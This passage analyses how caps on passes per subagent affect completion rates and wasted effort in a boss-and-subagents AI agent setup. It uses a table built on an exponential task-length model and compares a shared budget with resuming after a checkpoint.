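A simple model isolates the effect of the limit. Suppose subagents' tasks take 20 passes on average, with many short tasks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The boss agent again needs all 20 subagents to finish.

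| Cap on passes per subagent | Subagents cut off | All 20 finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 14% | 5% |
| 60 | 5% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 99.9% |

A cap of 60 passes, three times the average, produces the 5% failure rate from the earlier calculation. Raising it to 100 increases the chance that all 20 subagents finish from 36% to 87%, but a subagent stuck in a loop can then waste 40 more passes, about as much as two ordinary tasks. The higher cap is worthwhile if loops are rare. If all 20 subagents get stuck because they share a faulty brief, they can use 2,000 passes, compared with about 400 in an ordinary run. A shared limit of, say, 800 passes would reduce that loss while still letting any one subagent take 100.

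Retrying from scratch doesn't help a subagent whose task is simply long, because a task that takes 80 passes will hit a cap of 60 every time. If the subagent can resume for another 60 passes, only 0.25% of tasks remain unfinished, and all 20 finish 95% of the time. A single cap of 120 would give the same result, but pausing after 60 lets the boss agent see the partial work and refuse to resume a subagent that is repeating the same steps.
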